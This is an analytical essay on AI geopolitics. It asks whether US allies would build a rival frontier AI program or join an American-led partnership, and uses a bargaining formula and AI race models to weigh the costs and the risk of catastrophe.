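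In return, members would promise not to use more than 10<sup>27</sup> computing operations to train a model without the project's permission. That promise would prevent rival programs, but it would leave an ally with fewer alternatives if the United States broke its word.

MacAskill lists threats that allies could use to get such a treaty. They could withhold chipmaking machines, bar their citizens from working on American projects, start an "Airbus for AGI", or stockpile chips and offer them only to an international project. He admits that many of these steps go far beyond what governments would do today, but expects them to take bigger risks if they believe that whoever builds AGI first could leave them powerless. The threats might not need to be very credible, since the treaty would leave the United States in control of most decisions.

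He tentatively considers the project feasible and desirable, though he has grown more hesitant since writing the note and doesn't plan to develop it further. He worries about slow decisions and too much power in one place. He also thinks American leaders are more likely to see AI as something like electricity or the internet than to expect a sudden leap to superintelligence. In that case they would care mainly about sharing costs, and extreme threats from allies would be less plausible.

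### Who would build without Washington

Leicht expects the core members of a rival project to be the EU, Canada and Australia. He leaves out Britain, Japan and South Korea because of their ties to Washington and their need for security guarantees, but he would let them join later at a higher price. Other countries could buy guaranteed access without full voting rights.

The forecast could change quickly. Leicht points to how fast US-Canada relations worsened and suggests that one or two more cut-offs like the one in June could change who is willing to join.

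Comparing Leicht's list with Belfield's shows how much the joint project would lose. The likely members would bring Dutch lithography, Canadian researchers, French electricity and most of the money. They would lack the East Asian suppliers and the researchers in London. A project with both would worry Washington much more, but it would need the allies Leicht considers least reliable.

### When building beats bargaining

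A simple calculation shows what a coalition would have to believe before building made sense. Let *V* be the value of having frontier AI, and *F* the value of the fallback, such as open-weight models. If the coalition bargains, American access lasts with probability *a*, and the coalition gives up concessions worth *L* to get it. Bargaining is then worth:

*aV* + (1 − *a*)*F* − *L*

If the coalition builds, its rival reaches the frontier and stays there with probability *b*. The project costs *C*, and American retaliation costs another *R*. Building is worth:

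*bV* + (1 − *b*)*F* − *C* − *R*

Subtracting the first from the second gives the condition for building to be the better choice:

(*b* − *a*)(*V* − *F*) > *C* + *R* − *L*

The left side is the extra chance of having frontier AI, multiplied by how much better it is than the fallback. The right side is the extra cost of getting it by building.

Suppose, for illustration, that *V* − *F* is $3 trillion, *C* and *R* are $0.5 trillion each, and *L* is $0.1 trillion. The figure for *C* comes from Leicht's published estimate of $500 billion, and the others are assumptions. For scale, $3 trillion is about an eighth of the combined annual GDP of the EU, Canada and Australia.

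With these numbers, a rival is worth building only if *b* exceeds *a* by more than 0.9/3, or 0.3. If American access has a 40 percent chance of lasting, the rival needs more than a 70 percent chance of success. If access has a 70 percent chance or better, even a rival that was certain to succeed would not be worth the extra cost.

The next table changes one figure at a time.

| Illustrative case | Change | How far *b* must exceed *a* |
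|---|---|---|
| Starting case | None | 0.30 |
| The frontier matters much more | *V* − *F* rises to $10 trillion | 0.09 |
| A fast follower improves the fallback | *V* − *F* falls to $2 trillion | 0.45 |
| Retaliation includes less military protection | *R* rises to $1.5 trillion | 0.63 |
| The rival costs twice as much | *C* rises to $1 trillion | 0.47 |
| Washington charges heavily for access | *L* rises to $0.6 trillion | 0.13 |

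The fourth row helps explain Leicht's forecast. A coalition that included Japan and South Korea would have more military protection to lose, so it would need much better odds before building made sense. France has its own nuclear weapons and would lose less.

Leicht's argument for building depends on the second row. He describes a future in which frontier systems determine which countries are powerful, so *V* − *F* is enormous, and no ally can rely on Washington, so *a* is close to zero. Half a trillion dollars would then be a small price even for a risky project. A government that doubts either premise has a much weaker case for building, and Leicht expects governments to keep managing their dependence instead.

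### How a closed program changes the odds

If a consolidated program stopped selling its best models abroad, *a* would fall. Suppose it fell from 0.7 to 0.2. A rival program would then be worth building if it had at least a 50 percent chance of success, whereas before it would not have been worth building even if success were certain.

But closing the program would also lower *b*. The rival could no longer buy American coding agents or learn from American models, and it might lose its supply of chips. If *b* fell from 0.4 to 0.25 at the same time, the rival would offer better chances than keeping access, but only by 0.05, and it needs a margin of 0.3. A cut-off can therefore make allies much angrier without making a rival worth building.

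A coalition that expected the program to close would do better to start early, while it could still buy chips and hire from several American companies. But *a* would still look high then, and few finance ministers would spend $500 billion to insure against an event that might never happen.

Partnership works in the other direction by raising *a*, the chance of lasting access. If a treaty raised *a* from 0.4 to 0.7, it would be worth $0.9 trillion to the coalition. Allies could pay that much more than they would for an ordinary access deal and be no worse off, which supports Belfield's view that they would prefer a paid share. But the treaty would have to make access harder to withdraw. A usable copy of the weights in each member country could raise *a* a great deal, while a seat on a consultative committee might hardly change it.

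A fast follower raises *F*, the value of the fallback, so losing American access does less harm. An ally can build one and still bargain. Suppose a follower cost $50 billion, roughly the hardware bill for staying a year behind a leader whose methods were secret, and raised the value of the fallback by $1 trillion. It would pay for itself if the chance of losing access were above 5 percent. If secrecy left the follower so far behind that it added only $200 billion, the chance would have to exceed 25 percent.

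A follower also makes a full rival harder to justify, because a coalition with a good fallback gains less from reaching the frontier. Leicht fears that governments would choose the cheaper project and stop there, which on these numbers would often be sensible.

Building and bargaining are separate choices in the formula, but the coalition can also bargain by starting to build a rival. If a credible start raised *a* by 0.1, it would be worth $300 billion even if the coalition never finished the rival. Britain regained American nuclear cooperation in 1958 partly because it had built its own weapons. Starting could also lower *a* if Washington punished the coalition for it.

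The formula also leaves out any danger the rival creates for other people. A coalition would consider its own costs and its own share of the harm from an accident, but would have little reason to consider the harm to everyone else.

### What one American program does to racing

Forethought's 2024 analysis concluded that a single Western project would reduce racing among Western developers, but perhaps not by much. Teams inside the project could still compete, and regulation could restrain separate companies without merging them. Competition can also help safety, since companies have reasons to expose one another's failures and publish safety research that makes them look responsible.

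The effect on the race with China is less clear. The further ahead the United States is, the less it needs to rush and the longer it can pause at a dangerous moment. Combining the laboratories' compute might lengthen its lead, but bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas might shorten it. China might respond by merging its own developers, trying harder to steal model weights, or blockading Taiwan.

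Politics could also cancel the benefit of a longer lead. A government that had merged its companies to beat China would find it awkward to announce a pause, even if it were far ahead. Forethought's best guess, which it considers very uncertain, is that a merger would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate so much power.

The analysis counted Google DeepMind as American, because most of its data centers are in the United States, and assumed that no plausible AGI developer would exist outside the United States and China. That assumption would be wrong if an excluded ally built a frontier laboratory.

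### The effect of another competitor

Two models of AI races help show how much this would matter. The older, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), describes several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of precautions *s*, from 0 for none to 1 for complete safety. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down.

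The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. When *e* is 1, losing to a competitor is as bad as a disaster.

The table gives the chance of disaster from the paper's formulas, using the illustrative values *e* = 1 and *μ* = 2. With these values, dropping all precautions helps a team half as much as having the highest possible ability. Six teams could represent five American laboratories and one Chinese developer, two could represent a merged American program and China, and three could represent those two plus an allied rival.

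| What each team knows | Two teams | Three teams | Six teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% | 33% | 67% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 50% | 71% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 53% | 72% |

If all teams know each other's capabilities, a merger cuts the risk from 72 to 42 percent, and an allied rival then raises it to 53 percent. The risk is lower in every case when teams know less, because teams that don't know how close the race is have less reason to gamble.

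*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) models the speed of the race instead. In the model, labs compete for a commercial prize while AI advances from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its compute to use for making its models more capable. Going slower leaves more time for safety research, but a lab that slows down alone is more likely to lose the prize.

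Each of three racing labs will delay another month only if that reduces the cumulative hazard, a measure of the total danger during this period, by at least 0.083. If a common research rule covers all three, a reduction of 0.0025 is enough. The labs hurry because each counts only a third of the hazard it adds and arriving early improves its chance of winning.

Three labs finish this stage in 18 months with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Two take almost 28 months with a 53 percent chance, while four or five take less than 15 months with an 81 percent chance. A shared rule stretches the stage to 69 months and lowers the chance to 6 percent. A single lab without rivals would choose the same pace, by the same formula.

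These percentages depend on an assumed starting risk and are not forecasts. Gan took the 75 percent starting risk from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also tried 25 percent, which made the difference between racing and a common rule much smaller. The model also leaves out foreign rivals. If its labs could stand for countries, a merged American program racing China would face the 53 percent risk, and an equally capable allied rival would raise it back to 75 percent.

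### Why an allied laggard is different

Both models treat the competitors as equals, but an allied program would start years behind. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) similarly assumes two evenly matched players, but acknowledges that smaller sovereign states might also take part in the real race.

When all capabilities are public, the model by Armstrong and colleagues can show how a known laggard affects the leader's precautions. Suppose the leader takes precautions *s* and is ahead of the second team by Δ. To win, the second team must cut its own precautions to just under *s* − Δ, which is then also its chance of success. If it stays behind, it expects to gain *s*(1 − *e*) from the leader's success. It will therefore try to overtake whenever *s* is greater than Δ/*e*, so the leader keeps its precautions at Δ/*e*, or at complete safety if Δ is at least *e*.

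If the lead is 0.4 and the enmity is 1, the leader chooses precautions of 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60 percent. The lead is the distance to the second team, so if China is second, an ally in third place does not change either figure.

The model's assumption of equal enmity among all teams doesn't fit either, because Canada would mind an American success much less than China would. A simple extension gives each follower its own enmity, and the leader then has to worry about the follower with the smallest Δ/*e*. Suppose China is 0.4 behind with an enmity of 1, and an ally is 0.2 behind with an enmity of 0.25. China still holds the leader's precautions down to 0.4, because the ally would not try to overtake until precautions rose above 0.8.

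An ally that expected the United States to share its models might come to see an American victory as a serious loss once Washington refused. If the ally's enmity rose to 0.8, the leader's precautions would fall to 0.25. By shutting allies out, Washington could therefore create a competitor and make it more willing to take risks.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a leading state and a lagging state that each choose between pausing and racing, which carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. When the two are nearly even, racing is the only stable outcome unless they consider a loss of control bad enough. When the gap is wider, the leader may pause while the laggard keeps racing in the hope of overtaking it, a case the paper calls "Subversion".

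In the model, a mutual pause becomes easier when the winner gains less at the loser's expense. Partnership could therefore also discourage a lagging ally from racing, since an ally that expects to share in American success has less reason to race than one that expects to depend on American goodwill.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that participants who lagged were more inclined to choose unsafe development, and that participants also responded to their opponent's previous choice. A government has more advisers and more to lose than a participant in a game, but its leaders would face a similar temptation if they had promised voters a frontier model and were behind schedule.

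### Distant rivals, close rivals and slower American progress

If an allied program stayed two or three years behind, it would probably have little effect on American safety work, because China would remain the closer competitor. The allied program could still cause an accident, but it would usually be building systems the Americans already understood, and it could learn from American mistakes if the Americans shared them.

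An ally that feared sabotage or chip bans might hide its AI program's progress. American officials could then overestimate that progress and rush their own program unnecessarily, even if the ally were far behind.

A close allied rival would restore much of the pressure to race, especially if it overtook China. But the United States might find it easier to negotiate with an ally than with China. The United States and its allies already share military intelligence and develop technology together, so they could probably check compliance with an agreed limit on AI research more easily.

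The limit would have to bind both sides. In Gan's three-lab model, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent if one lab slows to the coordinated pace on its own, because its two rivals slow only partly. It falls to 6 percent if all three adopt that pace. An allied lab that only promised to be more careful than the Americans would therefore do much less good than a common rule.

Allies could also increase racing pressure without building a competitive model. Belfield warned that withholding resources from a US-only project would slow it relative to China. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, shrinking the American lead over China from 0.4 to 0.3 would raise the chance of disaster from 60 to 70 percent at maximum enmity. Even a failed allied program could shrink the lead if the coalition restricted supplies of memory or chipmaking machines to protect it.

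A rival allied project would also slow the American one by competing for the same chips and researchers. While chips were in short supply, three million for the allies could mean fewer for the Americans. Selling advanced chipmaking machines to China, as one of the threats on MacAskill's list implies, would do more damage because it would also help China catch up.

Slower American progress has some benefit for safety because researchers get more time before the most dangerous systems arrive. How much it helps depends on what Washington does with that time. Officials may accept the delay if China is far behind, but if China is close, they are likely to move people and computers from safety work to catching up.

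This makes supply restrictions a poor choice for an ally whose main concern is safety. Threatening them might still make sense as a way to win access, because a successful threat doesn't have to be carried out and so doesn't slow anyone down. But if the threat failed, the ally would have to either back down or carry it out and narrow the American lead.

### Partnership as a way to prevent rivals

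Partnership would avoid most of this. Members would put their chips, money and researchers into one program, and would have little reason to pay for another. Belfield also expects them to make the program less dangerous, because several governments would ask for evidence before a risky decision and could withdraw if it didn't satisfy them.

He ranks an allied project above both private companies and a purely American government project for safety, legitimacy, peaceful intent and resistance to misuse. He ranks it second on security, behind the American project, and last on feasibility. These rankings are his own judgment, which he presents as a contribution to an unsettled debate.

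Weaker security would be one of the main drawbacks. More governments would have access to secrets, and each would have staff whom spies could recruit or blackmail. The atomic spy Klaus Fuchs, for example, came to Los Alamos with the British team.

Belfield would keep the data centers in the United States and have American agencies guard them. Staff might work in windowless rooms without their phones, answer questions about their finances and private lives, and need permission to travel to conferences. He expects such rules to slow research and make hiring harder. A purely American project would have most of these problems too, but a partnership would have to apply the rules to people from several countries.

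Allies would prefer to have some of the computers at home, as MacAskill proposes, but that could slow training. Belfield cites an experiment in which a small model took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long to train when the training was distributed. The partners could avoid this delay by training each model in one country and running it in many, but they would then have to trust the country that trained it, probably the United States.

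Joint decisions would also take time. Under MacAskill's rules, four governments could delay a new model while they argued over a safety test, and that delay could prevent an accident. They could also delay it while they argued over which country would get the next data center, which would only help China catch up.

China might also see the partnership as a larger threat than an American project. Belfield's version would still deny China advanced chips, and Beijing would face most of the world's richest democracies working together. He hopes joint oversight would reassure Beijing, since a project with several members would struggle to hide a large training run and could share test results with outsiders. But if Beijing responded by spending more and taking greater risks, the partnership would have intensified the race with China even as it removed an allied competitor.

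A partnership would also prevent rival projects only among the countries that joined. The founding members MacAskill proposes include Britain, Japan and South Korea, which Leicht considers unlikely to back a competing project anyway. They do not include France, which could join later by buying a minority stake. But France accepted a similar position in Intelsat and then developed its own satellites and rocket. If it refused to join, it would have to build its own program without Dutch machines or German mirrors and lasers to bargain with, because the Netherlands and Germany would already be in the American program.
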